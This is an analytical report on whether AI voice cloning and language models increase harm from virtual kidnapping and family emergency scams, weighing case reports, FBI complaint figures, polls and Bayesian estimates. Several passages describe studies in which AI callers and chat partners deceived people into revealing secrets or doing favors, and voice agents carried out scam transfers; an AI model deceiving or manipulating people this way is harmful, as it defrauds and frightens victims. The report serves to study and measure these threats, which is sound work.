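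A parent can also be terrified without being fooled by the voice. O.C. Smith, the Los Angeles police sergeant, didn't recognize the voice that screamed at him in 2015. But the caller threatened to put a bullet in his daughter's head, and Smith told the Los Angeles Times that fear quickly overtook his doubts. Captain William Hayes of the same department thought that a scream in the background was "enough to get almost anybody".

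Kushner, writing seven years after the call, writes that Smith heard "his daughter" cry for help. Someone who read only that version could think the caller had imitated her voice. Smith's own statements from 2017 are better evidence. He told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't recognize the voice, and he said the same in the Associated Press story that CBS News carried.

Other parents would have noticed that a stranger's voice was wrong and hung up. The listening tests suggest that a clone could fool many of them, but the tests don't measure how many such parents there are.

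### The conversation

The caller who makes the threats doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, so voice cloning doesn't help with that role. But a language model connected to speech software could fill it, and could also let the supposed child answer questions, which a recording can't do.

Researchers have tested simulated scams on people, but for ethical reasons they asked for information or small favors instead of ransoms. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) called the work phones of 3,000 university staff, who didn't know about the study, and played recorded messages asking for the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) had a human caller claim to be from an invented government agency in calls to 644 people in the Chicago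 area, whose average age was nearly 86.

Figueiredo and colleagues used an AI caller. They asked 240 volunteers to play a company secretary and answer three calls. In one of the calls, the caller tried to extract a password or another secret that the researchers had made up. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with humans, but in text chats. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. Each partner then asked them for a favor.

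| Experiment | Who made contact | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded voice | Entering any digits | 4.9% of people called |
| Yu and colleagues | Human caller | Giving personal information | About 12% of people called |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | AI caller | Revealing a made-up secret | 52% of people who took the calls |
| Gressel and colleagues | Human, by text | Doing the favor | 18% |
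| Gressel and colleagues | AI, by text | Doing the favor | 46% |

The AI caller's 52% and the human caller's 12% aren't comparable. The 12% is a share of all 644 people, including those who never picked up. Yu and colleagues reached only 203 of them, and about 38% of those gave personal information. That information was real, whereas the AI caller's volunteers were paid to act as a helpful secretary and gave away a fictional company's secrets.

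How the volunteers understood their role greatly affected whether they revealed the secret. In the study by Figueiredo and colleagues, 77% revealed it when told only to be professional, compared with 33% when told that the company had already suffered phone scams and that employees had to protect its information.

Only the text experiment by Gressel and colleagues compares humans and AI directly. It is good evidence that a language model can win people's trust over a week of friendly chat, but weaker evidence about virtual kidnapping, where the caller has a few seconds to convince the victim and doesn't need to be liked.

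In the test by Tu and colleagues, the story seems to have mattered more than the voice. A message about a tax lawsuit probably tricked 2 of 300 people when a synthetic voice read it and 6 of 300 when a human had recorded it, a difference that could be due to chance. When both messages used the same synthetic voice and a local area code, the tax message tricked 6 of 300 people, while one about withheld university pay tricked 21. The synthetic voices of 2019 were much worse than today's, so a modern one might do as well as the human recording, but even the human recording made much less difference than the more relevant story.

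ViKing also had weaknesses that would matter more in a ransom call. It tended to interrupt people who were spelling something out. When one participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it invented one, and the participant ended the call. A virtual kidnapper who invented a child's hair color would also risk the victim hanging up. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 stalled the caller, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, which is the kind of delay a human kidnapper uses threats to prevent.

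These calls were all much shorter than a virtual kidnapping can be. Figueiredo and colleagues capped theirs at ten minutes, while the Hotel Tango calls went on for hours. An AI caller would have to stay frightening and consistent for that long while responding to traffic, bank tellers and a crying parent. Today's models might be able to do this, but these experiments didn't test it.

### The language

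Translation might change this crime more than voice cloning does. Calls in English reached far more Americans than earlier calls in Spanish had, and software that let any prisoner threaten people in any language could widen the pool of victims in the same way. Callers wouldn't need a more convincing voice or any research on their victims.

Criminals already use AI to translate in other scams. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims, and describe technical teams that built translation tools with language models for romance scams. In these scams, a worker befriends someone online and then steers them into a fake investment.

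Those scams use text messages, where a pause of 30 seconds looks normal. On the phone, a kidnapper who hesitated before every reply would give the parent time to think. This delay is becoming less of an obstacle, since GPT-4o could already reply almost at once in 2024. But a live translator has to wait for enough of a sentence to translate it, and the translated threat still has to sound threatening.

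### Proof of life

The callers in Hotel Tango had no hostage to photograph, so the only evidence they could offer was a scream. The FBI warned in December 2025 that criminals were now altering photos from social media and other public sites to use as fake evidence of a kidnapping. They usually text the family, claim to have kidnapped a relative, threaten violence and then send what looks like a genuine photo or video. Closer inspection often shows mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo or a body with the wrong proportions. Some criminals set the message to disappear before the family can study it, and the FBI advises taking a screenshot.

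The warning doesn't mention AI or give figures for cases or losses, but TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI* reported that criminals were using generative AI to create deepfake videos. That may be true of some cases, but a tattoo would also be missing if someone had pasted a face onto a stock photo.

Making a convincing picture of a particular person in captivity once took skill with photo-editing software, but an image generator can do it in minutes. A picture also identifies the supposed victim in a way that a scream doesn't, which may persuade parents who would have doubted the voice.

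Texting a fake picture has drawbacks for the criminal, though. He must know who the relative is, so he can't send it to random numbers. It gives the family something to examine and show to the police. A text message also leaves the phone free, so a mother can call her daughter while the criminal waits for a reply. Fake pictures are probably most dangerous when that call goes unanswered, as it would for a family whose relative really is missing.

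### The number of calls

Research and cloning take time that a caller could spend dialing. If they cut him from 100 calls a day to 10, each call must earn ten times as much for him to break even:

required income per call = old income per call × old number of calls ÷ new number of calls

In the illustrative month, a prisoner dials 3,000 numbers and earns $10,500, or $3.50 per number. The table shows what it would take for him to earn the same amount with fewer calls, if each payment is still $1,500.

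| Calls per day | Calls per month | Income needed per call | Share of calls that must end in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | $3.50 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 1,500 | $7 | 0.47% |
| 10 | 300 | $35 | 2.3% |

A tenfold improvement is possible because most cold calls fail at once. If a third of people still answer and 14% of those who believe the caller still pay, a caller who makes 300 calls reaches 100 people. For a tenfold improvement, 50 of them would have to believe him, up from 5 before.

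Much of that tenfold improvement could come from the research alone, without the cloned voice. A caller who has studied the family doesn't waste time on people without children, and he can name the daughter before her mother does. Knowing these details also makes a generic scream more convincing.

Comparing two callers who both do research isolates the effect of cloning. If one makes 12 calls a day with a generic scream and the other makes 10 because he also clones a voice, the clone has to raise income per call by only 20% to make up for the lost calls. A criminal who already studies families has good reason to take up cloning, unlike a prisoner who dials at random. Price is hardly an obstacle for either, since Barrington and colleagues mention a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month.

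Automating the research also reduces how much more a cold caller must earn per call to benefit from it. If software researched families and prepared voices quickly enough for him to make 50 calls a day instead of 100, each call would need to earn only twice as much as before to match his earlier income. If he could still make 100, any increase in earnings per call would add to his profit.

Software could also make the calls. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful ViKing call at between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the person was. Multiplying each cost by the group's success rate gives about 39 cents per answered call for both the least and most wary groups. At that price, 1,000 answered calls would cost about $390, while the prisoner in the illustrative month earns $10,500 from the same number. AI calls could lead to a ransom payment one twenty-seventh as often as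 his and still cover their cost. Ransom calls that lasted for hours would cost more, but prices have probably fallen since 2024.

The saving in labor might be smaller than this suggests. Suppose the prisoner spends one minute on each of the 3,000 numbers and an hour on each of the 50 people who believe him. He then spends 50 hours on dialing and failed calls and another 50 on frightened parents. If software did the dialing and passed him only the people who believed the story, he could deal with 100 of them in the same 100 hours and earn twice as much. To earn much more than that, he would have to let the software make the threats as well.

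Mass calling also attracts attention. When Tu and colleagues began phoning university staff, the journalism school noticed the scam in under three hours and later emailed a warning to its whole staff. Within four and a half hours, the university's telephone office started blocking the calls because their volume was tying up its lines. The researchers had to ask for their numbers to be unblocked, but a criminal would have to find new ones.

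### Collecting the money

Generative AI changes the collection of payments least. The Hotel Tango prisoners needed people on the outside to pick up wire transfers and cash, which voice cloning can't do.

Scam compounds rely on people for this stage too. At one Myanmar company with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, work that a language model could largely take over. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to pass the conversation to senior managers, who took the money.

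In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), researchers had AI voice agents attempt several scams, including bank transfers, and checked on the bank's real website that the money had moved. A researcher played the victim and believed whatever the agent said, so the experiment tested whether the software could carry out the steps of a transfer, not whether it could persuade anyone to allow one. A criminal would also need an account that the police couldn't trace to him.

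Payment apps have probably done more than AI to help virtual kidnappers collect ransoms, because victims no longer have to drive to a bank and then to a wire office. Faster payment leaves less time for the supposedly kidnapped child to call home and reveal the hoax.

If AI increased the number of paying families from 7 a month to 70, the caller would need ten times as many transfers, and more accounts or couriers to receive them. He would have to share more of the money, and any of those helpers could lead the police to him, as Acosta did.

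## How to tell whether a cloned voice was used

Most public claims that a virtual kidnapper used a cloned voice rest on what the victim heard. For example, WSLS (2026), a Virginia television station, reported that scammers had used AI to mimic the daughter of Deborah Del Mastro, a California mother. The station concluded this because Del Mastro had heard a voice that "sounded just like her" daughter, who hadn't been on the phone.

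The reasoning goes like this:

1. The victim recognized the voice as their relative's.
2. Only a clone could have caused that, because the relative wasn't on the phone.
3. So the caller used AI.

Victims who say they recognized the voice usually do sincerely remember recognizing it, but this doesn't show that the voice was cloned. Parents believed they heard their children in virtual kidnapping calls before voice cloning was common.

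### Parents who recognized a stranger

In 2018 Arbuthnot told KQED that victims of the Hotel Tango calls were traumatized "because they really believe that they heard their daughter or their son". He told AARP that the prisoners kept dialing until they reached a parent who thought the recording sounded like their daughter. In the illustrative month, 50 of the 1,000 people who answered believed the caller. Those 50 might later tell the police that they had heard their child, while most of the other 950 would have nothing to report.

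*'Virtual kidnapping' scam targets Orange County parents for ransom* (Munoz, 2019) describes a father who overheard a female voice and thought it was his daughter's. The caller sent him to a bank to withdraw $5,000 and then to another city to wire it.

Kathie Gross's call is a harder test of the second premise, because the voice she recognized also answered her. Gross got the call in about 2018 and described it in AARP's podcast episode *Scammers Use Fear in Virtual Extortion Scams*. She heard a panicked "Mom?" and then a girl saying that some people had put her in a van. Gross called her Jordan and asked where she was. In FOX 35 Orlando's *'Virtual kidnapping' scam targeting Central Florida families*, Gross said that the voice had sounded exactly like her daughter and that she had been 100 percent convinced.

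A man then took the phone, asked if she was Kathie Gross and told her not to hang up. He said, "We have him," although Jordan is a girl.

A gang that had found recordings of Jordan and cloned her voice would probably have known that. More likely, the man already had Gross's name and picked up "Jordan" when she said it, while a live accomplice played the daughter. Phone scammers in 2018 were also unlikely to have software that could hold a conversation in a particular child's voice.

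Gross hung up, reasoning that real kidnappers would call back. She then spent about five minutes on hold with the school, which couldn't find Jordan because she was still in an English class when she should have been in PE. Gross was frightened for about 15 minutes. Her decision to hang up suggests she was less certain during the call than she later remembered, and the school's failure to find Jordan may have made the voice seem more convincing in hindsight.

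Gross also explained why she believed the caller was her daughter, Jordan. Jordan had been having problems at school, so Gross had a reason to expect her voice before hearing it and was "almost not surprised" to get an upset call from her.

Caller ID can also lead people to expect a relative's voice. CBS News' *AI phone scam creates voice replicas of "kidnapped" loved ones* describes a call to Juliette Goodrich, a CBS anchor in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her daughter's picture, number and nickname appeared on the screen, and Goodrich answered with "Hi honey!" before she had heard anyone speak. Someone who has just greeted her daughter is likely to hear the next voice as her daughter's, especially if it is crying. The story presents the call as an AI scam, and it may have been one, but the caller could have been convincing without a cloned voice.

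### How much recognition should count

Recognition is still some evidence of a clone, since a good clone should produce it more often than a stranger's scream does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it should count:

chance of a clone, given recognition = (share of calls with a clone × share of clone victims who report recognition) ÷ share of all victims who report recognition

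Nobody has measured these shares, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people report virtual kidnapping calls to the police, and the caller used a cloned voice in 10% of the calls. Of the 100 people who heard a clone, 90 (90%) say they recognized the voice. Of the 900 who heard something else, 540 (60%) say the same. So 630 people report recognizing the voice, and 90 of them (14%) heard a clone.

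An investigator who knew nothing about the voice should have put the chance that it was cloned at 10%. A victim's report of recognizing the voice raises that chance only to 14%, because most people who say they recognized the voice heard a stranger.

The result depends on how common clones are and on how often people recognize voices that aren't clones. This table varies both and keeps the share of clone victims who report recognizing the voice at 90%.

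| Share of reported calls that use a clone | If 60% of other victims report recognition | If 20% do | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% | 95% |

A parent's recognition of the voice is near-proof of cloning only if clones are already common and people hardly ever mistake a stranger's voice for their child's. Clones may be common by now, but Operation Hotel Tango makes it hard to believe that such mistakes are so rare.

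A victim's report of recognizing the voice is weak evidence that it was cloned, because the police hear mainly from people who took the call seriously. A parent who notices that the voice is wrong usually hangs up and reports nothing, so recognition is common among victims who come forward, whether or not the voice was cloned. If 95% of clone victims and 90% of the others reported it, recognition would raise the chance of a clone from 10% to only 10.5%. The rates from Barrington's listening test (83% for clones and 11% for similar voices) would raise it from 10% to 46%, but they don't carry over to police reports because her listeners judged every pair they heard.

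Some victims who heard a stranger's voice admit that they didn't recognize it, as O.C. Smith did when he told the Associated Press about his call. So the share who say they recognized the voice is below 100%, but 60% could easily be too low.

### Deborah Del Mastro's call

The best-known American case of 2026 shows how little other evidence there may be. In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her written testimony to a Senate committee, Del Mastro (2026) says the call began at 10:22 a.m. on May 14. She was having breakfast with her husband in Martinez, near San Francisco, when a man called from a local number and asked who she was. She asked him the same question. He said he had her daughter there and asked whether she had panic attacks.

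Then Del Mastro heard crying and a panicked apology. "IT WAS HER VOICE," she writes. The man came back on and said that her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah, had seen a drug deal. He claimed that he had 10 pounds of cocaine in his trunk and that his boss in a Mexican cartel wanted $20,000.

The call lasted five and a half hours. Del Mastro sent $2,000 to Mexico from a Walmart, and the man told her the payment had failed and she would have to send it again. She didn't have the money, so he settled for another $500. She locked her keys in the car and had to phone her husband, Paul, who was drawn in too and sent $1,700. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, now sad, saying it was sorry and loved her. A second, harsher man demanded $2,000 more and accepted $1,200, all the couple had left. In total they lost $5,400.

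The caller named one shop after another where he said he would release Sarah. When she wasn't at the last one, Del Mastro phoned her. Sarah answered quietly because she was at work.

Apart from the voice, the whole call could have taken place in 2015. Callers were already telling parents then that a daughter had seen too much, and Audrey Tognotti's caller told her that her child had been "in the wrong place at the wrong time", according to the Santa Barbara Independent. Keeping the phone line open in the shops, demanding wire transfers to Mexico and claiming that a payment had failed are equally old tactics.

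The case for a clone is that Del Mastro recognized the voice twice, hours apart and in two different moods. She is also a Navy veteran who describes herself as good in a crisis. Cheap cloning services were easy to find by 2026, and a 37-year-old may well have left recordings of herself online.

Other details suggest that the voice was not cloned. A caller who had prepared a clone of Sarah's voice for her mother would have known whose number he was dialing, but this one began by asking, "Who is this?" He may have been pretending, but a cold caller would not have known. In every published version of the call, the voice says only things that almost any daughter might say, such as "I'm so sorry, Mom", with no name or private detail. The question about panic attacks also came before the voice, both in the mother's testimony and in WFMD's *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare*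 (2026). It gave her a reason to expect a voice distorted by panic, so she would have been less troubled by anything that sounded wrong.

The question might also mean that the caller had researched Sarah. But panic attacks are common enough to guess at, and a wrong guess would have done him little harm, since he could have said she was having one now. The call fits a stock recording or a live accomplice at least as well as it fits a clone, and Del Mastro's account doesn't show which it was.

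### How the call became an AI case

The earliest report is *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), which San Francisco's ABC station published on May 24. It states as fact that scammers used AI to mimic the daughter, but it quotes the police only as saying that they are investigating. Its only evidence is Del Mastro's recognition of the voice and an interview with Erin West, the founder of the anti-scam organization Operation Shamrock. West explained that scammers can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, often taken from social media or phone calls. Her explanation describes what the technology can do and is not evidence that the man who phoned Del Mastro used it.

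Two days later, Leib (2026) was more careful in the headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, but a photo caption in the same ABC News story called it an "AI-generated kidnap scam". The WSLS story followed a week after that and left out "suspected". In *AI Scammers Clone Daughter’s Voice, Mother Wires $5,400 in Fake Kidnapping*, Landes stated as fact that the scammers had taken the audio from the daughter's social media, which West had mentioned only as a common source.

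By July, the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine*, an announcement of a hearing on fraud against older people, had listed Del Mastro as the victim of an AI-enabled scam. Her written testimony doesn't mention AI, but according to WZMQ's *Senators Warn of Scammers Using AI to Exploit People, Older Americans* (2026), she blamed voice cloning when she spoke at the hearing. By then journalists had been describing the call that way for two months.

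In October, Knutsson (2026) called the case an "AI voice clone scam" in the Fox News article *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare*. Arshad (2026) repeated the claim in the headline of a Fortune article, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, but the article refers more cautiously to "what sounded like her daughter" and says the Martinez police are investigating. None of this coverage cites a police finding about how the caller produced the voice.

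Two public databases of AI incidents also list the case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one, which automatically collects incidents from news stories. Its entry, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss*, includes a machine-written explanation that calls this "a clear case" in which the use of an AI system led to harm, though a notice on the page says the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* (2026) is more tentative, using "reportedly" and "alleged" throughout. Its only source is the ABC story, and it dates the incident to May 24, the day that story was published, rather than to the call ten days earlier.

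A reader could find ten pages that attribute the case to AI, but they all go back to one mother's recognition of a voice, so they amount to a single piece of evidence.

Readers should treat police statements with the same care. The City of Pocatello (2025), in Idaho, announced that its police had received three reports of virtual kidnapping calls and had "determined that the scammers may be using" AI to make fake images, videos and audio. The words "may be" mean that the police didn't know whether the scammers had used AI, even though "determined" suggests the result of an investigation.

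### The FBI's AI label

In 2025, IC3 started labeling complaints that refer to AI, and it counted 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million (IC3, 2026). The label applies to complaints "reporting AI-related information", so it depends on whether the person filing mentioned AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article for security professionals, reports more than 1 million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses in total, so labeled complaints made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

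Very little of this money has anything to do with virtual kidnapping.

| IC3 complaints labeled as AI-related, 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

IC3 puts family emergency scams under confidence and romance fraud, but its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm, so most virtual kidnappings probably belong under extortion. If all of them were filed there, the AI-labeled virtual kidnappings reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims at most $2.9 million, and probably much less, because extortion also includes threats to expose someone, for example with fake nude pictures. This limit isn't firm, because the complaints listed by type add up to only about 13,500, leaving roughly 8,900 AI-labeled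 complaints and $95 million in losses without a type.

IC3 also reports that victims lost more than $5 million to distress scams, its name for family emergency scams. It is unclear whether this figure covers all distress scams or only complaints that mentioned AI. Even if it covers only those complaints, it is the amount lost by people who thought AI was involved, whether or not it was. Many readers will take it for the amount lost to cloned voices because it appears in a passage about voice cloning.

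SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", arguing that victims often don't notice AI. For example, someone who lost their savings to a fake investment adviser has no way of knowing whether a language model wrote the adviser's messages. IC3 makes the same point about investment fraud, where total losses were above $8 billion. Many victims also never file a complaint.

IC3's count of AI complaints is a minimum only if those complaints really involved AI, and nobody has checked them. A parent who recognized a voice and then read about cloning could easily blame AI for a call like the one Kathie Gross got. In other complaints, the AI may be part of the scammer's sales pitch, such as an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist. IC3 also doesn't seem to count AI complaints consistently. One part of its report lists 7,623 complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses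 of $659 million, and another lists 8,712, with losses of $742 million.

The label can overcount clones and also miss real ones. In the illustration with 1,000 victims, 100 heard a clone and 630 reported recognizing the voice. If half of those 630 blamed AI in their complaints and nobody else did, the FBI would label 315 complaints, more than three times the true number of clones. Only 45 of those 315 victims would have heard a clone, and the label would miss the other 55 who did.

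At the July hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that older Americans lost nearly $8 billion to scams in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, "due in part to the increased sophistication of AI technology", WZMQ reported. IC3's figure for people aged 60 and over is $7.7 billion, of which $352 million, or 4.5%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI's figures don't establish that AI was part of the cause, but she may still be right, because victims don't report AI they didn't notice.

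### Polls and collections of cases

Polls about AI scams produce much higher figures than FBI complaints do. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, about six times the share in FBI complaints. This may be partly because people are more likely to mention AI when an interviewer brings it up. Surveys can also only record what victims believe about the voice they heard.

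The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 poll by McAfee, which sells security software. One in four of the roughly 7,000 adults it polled in seven countries said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Only 10% said it had happened to them, and the other 15% said it had happened to someone they knew.

Adding people who got a call to people who know someone who did doesn't give the share of people affected. If one woman gets a call and tells 20 friends about it, a pollster who reaches all of them will count 21 people with experience of an AI voice scam. The friends are also relying on her word that the voice was cloned, and she may only have inferred that from how familiar it sounded.

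An academic paper published in 2026 puts the share of Americans affected by AI voice scams at one in four. But the original figure covered seven countries and included people who only knew a victim. A reader who trusted the paper would think the scams had reached more than 60 million American adults.

Incident databases such as the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are useful for finding examples, but they collect only cases described as involving AI. They leave out virtual kidnappings in which nobody mentioned AI, so they can't show what share of calls use a cloned voice, just as a list of plane crashes can't show what share of flights crash.

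The databases draw on news coverage, which is also selective. Reporters are more likely to write about a victim who lost money and will appear on camera, and a new technology makes the story more interesting. Gross's call became a news story about virtual kidnapping in 2019. If she had gotten the same call in 2026 and described it in the same words, "It sounded exactly like her", it could well have become a story about AI, and a database would have added an entry. The number of entries could therefore rise quickly even if callers did nothing differently.

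### What better evidence would look like

A recording of the call is better evidence than a victim's memory. An analyst could compare the voice with real recordings of the relative and look for traces left by speech software, although a phone line removes some of them. The relative could also listen to the recording. Sarah might have recognized a sentence from one of her videos, which would mean the caller could have played back her real voice without any AI. News reports rarely mention that possibility.

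Recordings from several victims would be even more useful, because if two unrelated families heard exactly the same sobbing, that would show it was a stock recording and not a clone of either child. This check needs no special software, and it would have worked well on the Hotel Tango calls.

Automatic detectors can sort through more recordings than people can, but as with recognition, many of the calls they flag can be false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of human voices. If 10% of calls use a clone, a third of the recordings it flags will be of human voices. Investigators would need to test the detector on phone calls known to be real or cloned before relying on its results.

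A seized phone or computer could show whether the caller used a cloned voice in a particular case. Investigators might find a recording of the supposed victim, an account with a cloning service, and an audio file of the plea created before the call. A stock recording would suggest that the caller didn't use a clone. It is hard to seize the device when the caller is in another country, possibly in prison with a smuggled phone that he can throw away.

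Confessions can help too, depending on who confesses. Acosta led the FBI to the prisoners in Mexico City, but someone who only collects the money may not know how the caller produced the voice. The caller would know, and so would an accomplice who did the screaming. Either might lie, so a confession is most useful when it matches a file or a recording.

Companies that sell voice cloning may also hold evidence. Arshad describes a March 2025 assessment by Consumer Reports, in which researchers could easily clone a voice from public audio with four of six products. Users only had to tick a box to confirm that they had the right to do it. The assessment shows that a caller could easily have made a clone, but it doesn't show that he did. If such a company keeps its customers' uploads and the text they enter, the police could search for the daughter's voice or for the words her mother heard. A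 match from before the call would be very strong evidence that the voice was cloned. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the caller might have used another company or run the software on his own computer.

A South Korean analysis of 3,959 recordings that people had reported shows that recordings can be gathered on a large scale. The detection method's error rate then matters a great deal. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human voices as cloned would flag about 198 of these recordings even if no caller had used AI.

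In February 2026 a South Korean regulator also issued an alert about calls with AI-generated crying. Regulators sensibly issue alerts before they have proof, so an alert confirms the use of AI only if someone has tested the recordings behind it. Even then, AI-generated crying isn't necessarily voice cloning. A caller can use software to generate the sobs of a child who doesn't exist and play them to every parent he reaches, as the prisoners in Mexico City did with a recording of a friend.

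## How to estimate the added harm

The simplest estimate needs two numbers. Let s be the share of calls in which the caller uses a cloned voice, and let k be the factor by which a clone multiplies the payment rate. If callers make as many calls as before and the average payment stays the same, ordinary calls earn what they always did and clone calls earn k times as much:

losses with cloning = losses without cloning × (1 − s + s × k)

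If callers use voice clones in a share s of calls, and a clone multiplies the payment rate by k, losses rise by a fraction s × (k − 1). For example, if callers use clones in 20% of calls and a clone doubles the payment rate, losses rise by 20%. The share and the payment rate must cover the same set of calls, such as all answered calls.

For the clone calls alone, the formula is:

attributable fraction = (k − 1) ÷ k

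With k = 2 the fraction is a half, so $2.5 million of a $5 million loss in clone calls is uplift. The uplift would be about $450,000 with k = 1.1 and $4 million with k = 5. So even if police knew exactly which calls used a clone, they would know very little about the uplift until somebody measured k.

The table applies the formulas to a crime that would cost victims $10 million a year without cloning.

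| Share of calls with a clone (s) | Effect on payment rate (k) | Total losses | Losses in clone calls | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | $12.0m | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| 50% | 1.2 | $11.0m | $6.0m | $1.0m |
| 5% | 5 | $12.0m | $2.5m | $2.0m |
| 50% | 0.9 | $9.5m | $4.5m | −$0.5m |

Victims lose more than twice as much to calls with cloned voices in the second row as in the third, but the cloning adds only half as much harm. In the last row, some parents who would have paid after hearing a generic scream don't pay because the clone is unconvincing.

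Estimating k requires comparing clone calls with ordinary calls whose callers know the same amount about similar families. Callers who clone a voice have usually researched the family too, so simply dividing the payment rate of clone calls by that of ordinary calls would mix the effect of the research with that of the clone.

The same arithmetic applies to fear. If a clone multiplies the share of people who believe the caller by k, the number of people who spend part of a day thinking that a gang has their child rises by s × (k − 1). That rise could be large even if payments hardly changed.

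### When callers change their habits

Cloning can also change how many calls people make and how much they demand. If it multiplies the number of calls by n and the average payment in clone calls by m, then:

losses with cloning = losses without cloning × n × (1 − s + s × k × m)

Suppose callers make 20% fewer calls because research takes time (n = 0.8), half of those calls use a voice clone, and a clone doubles the payment rate and raises the average payment by 20%. Losses rise from $10 million to $13.6 million, so the uplift is $3.6 million.

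Counting only the clone calls gives a higher figure. Victims lost $9.6 million in those calls, and 58% of that, or $5.6 million, would not have been lost in the same calls without a clone. This figure is $2 million higher because it leaves out the money that other families kept when callers no longer had time to phone them.

The attributable fraction calculated from k can also understate the added harm. If translation software let prisoners make twice as many calls without making any call more convincing, losses would double but the fraction would be zero.

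Some of the callers may also have switched to extortion from another crime. If the people behind the $3.6 million rise would otherwise have stolen $1.5 million by posing as bank employees, the added harm across all phone crime is $2.1 million.

Nobody has measured s, k, n or m for virtual kidnapping or for family emergency scams. An alternative is to compare total losses before and after voice cloning became cheap.

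### Losses before and after cheap cloning

American figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison for family emergency scams, but not for virtual kidnapping. The IC3 loss figure for 2021 comes from McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, and the figure for 2022 comes from The Investigator Blog's *Elderly People Lost Unbelievable $3.1 Billion in Scams in 2022*. The two later figures come from the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and IC3's report for 2025.

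| Year | Name of the category | Whose losses | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Grandparent scams | Older adults | About $6.5m |
| 2022 | Grandparent scams | Older adults | $3.8m |
| 2024 | Emergency scams | All ages | $2.7m |
| 2025 | Distress scams | Probably all ages | Over $5m |

These figures omit 2023, when cloning services began to spread. Losses rose by at least 85% in a year when measured from 2024, but fell by roughly a quarter when measured from 2021, even though the 2021 figure covers only older victims. An article could therefore quote these figures accurately either to warn about cloned voices or to dismiss the threat.

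The 2024 and 2025 figures may not count the same cases. The 2024 figure covers 357 complaints and is not about AI, while the 2025 figure comes from IC3's chapter on AI and has no complaint count. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, describes the $5 million as part of the losses from schemes involving AI.

The chapter's wording suggests otherwise. IC3 describes its losses from business email fraud, romance scams, employment scams and investment fraud with phrases such as "involving AI" or "with a likely AI-nexus", but uses no such phrase for the $5 million. So the figure probably covers every distress scam reported in 2025, and the comparison with 2024 is probably fair. If it covers only complaints that mention AI, total losses were higher than $5 million and the true rise was above 85%.

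Even a fair comparison rests on very few cases. The average loss in 2024 was about $7,600, so about 300 more victims would account for the whole increase. Fewer would be enough if they each lost as much as Sharon Brightwell, a retired teacher in Florida who handed a courier $15,000 in cash in July 2025. AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026) describes her call, in which a sobbing caller whom she took for her daughter claimed to have been in an accident. One busy ring that used couriers could have caused much of the national rise, whether or not it cloned voices.

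The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud reports separately, but its most widely quoted totals combine all kinds of fraud. People reported losing $8.8 billion in 2022, according to AARP's *Americans Lost Record-Breaking $8.8 Billion to Scams in 2022*, and $16 billion in 2025, according to Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026). For people aged 60 and over, the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) gives losses of about $600 million in 2020 and $2.4 billion in 2024. A few million dollars in losses from family emergency scams wouldn't be noticeable in totals this large, so they can't serve as a second before-and-after series.

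Fraud overall was growing fast before voice cloning became cheap. Losses that older people reported to IC3 rose by 74% in 2021 (FBI, *2021 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report*) and by another 84% in 2022 (FBI, *2022 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report*), but their reported losses to grandparent scams fell by about 40% in 2022.

### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison treats the entire change in reported losses between two dates as the effect of voice cloning, but several other developments in the same years could also have raised or lowered those losses.

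Publicity is the most obvious other explanation for the rise in reported losses, because it makes victims more likely to report. The FBI warned about criminals' use of generative AI in December 2024, just before the year in which reported losses rose.

IC3 also renamed the category from grandparent scams to emergency scams and then to distress scams, a name broad enough to cover a call from a supposed friend. The AI label didn't exist before 2025, so AI-labeled losses can't be compared with earlier years.

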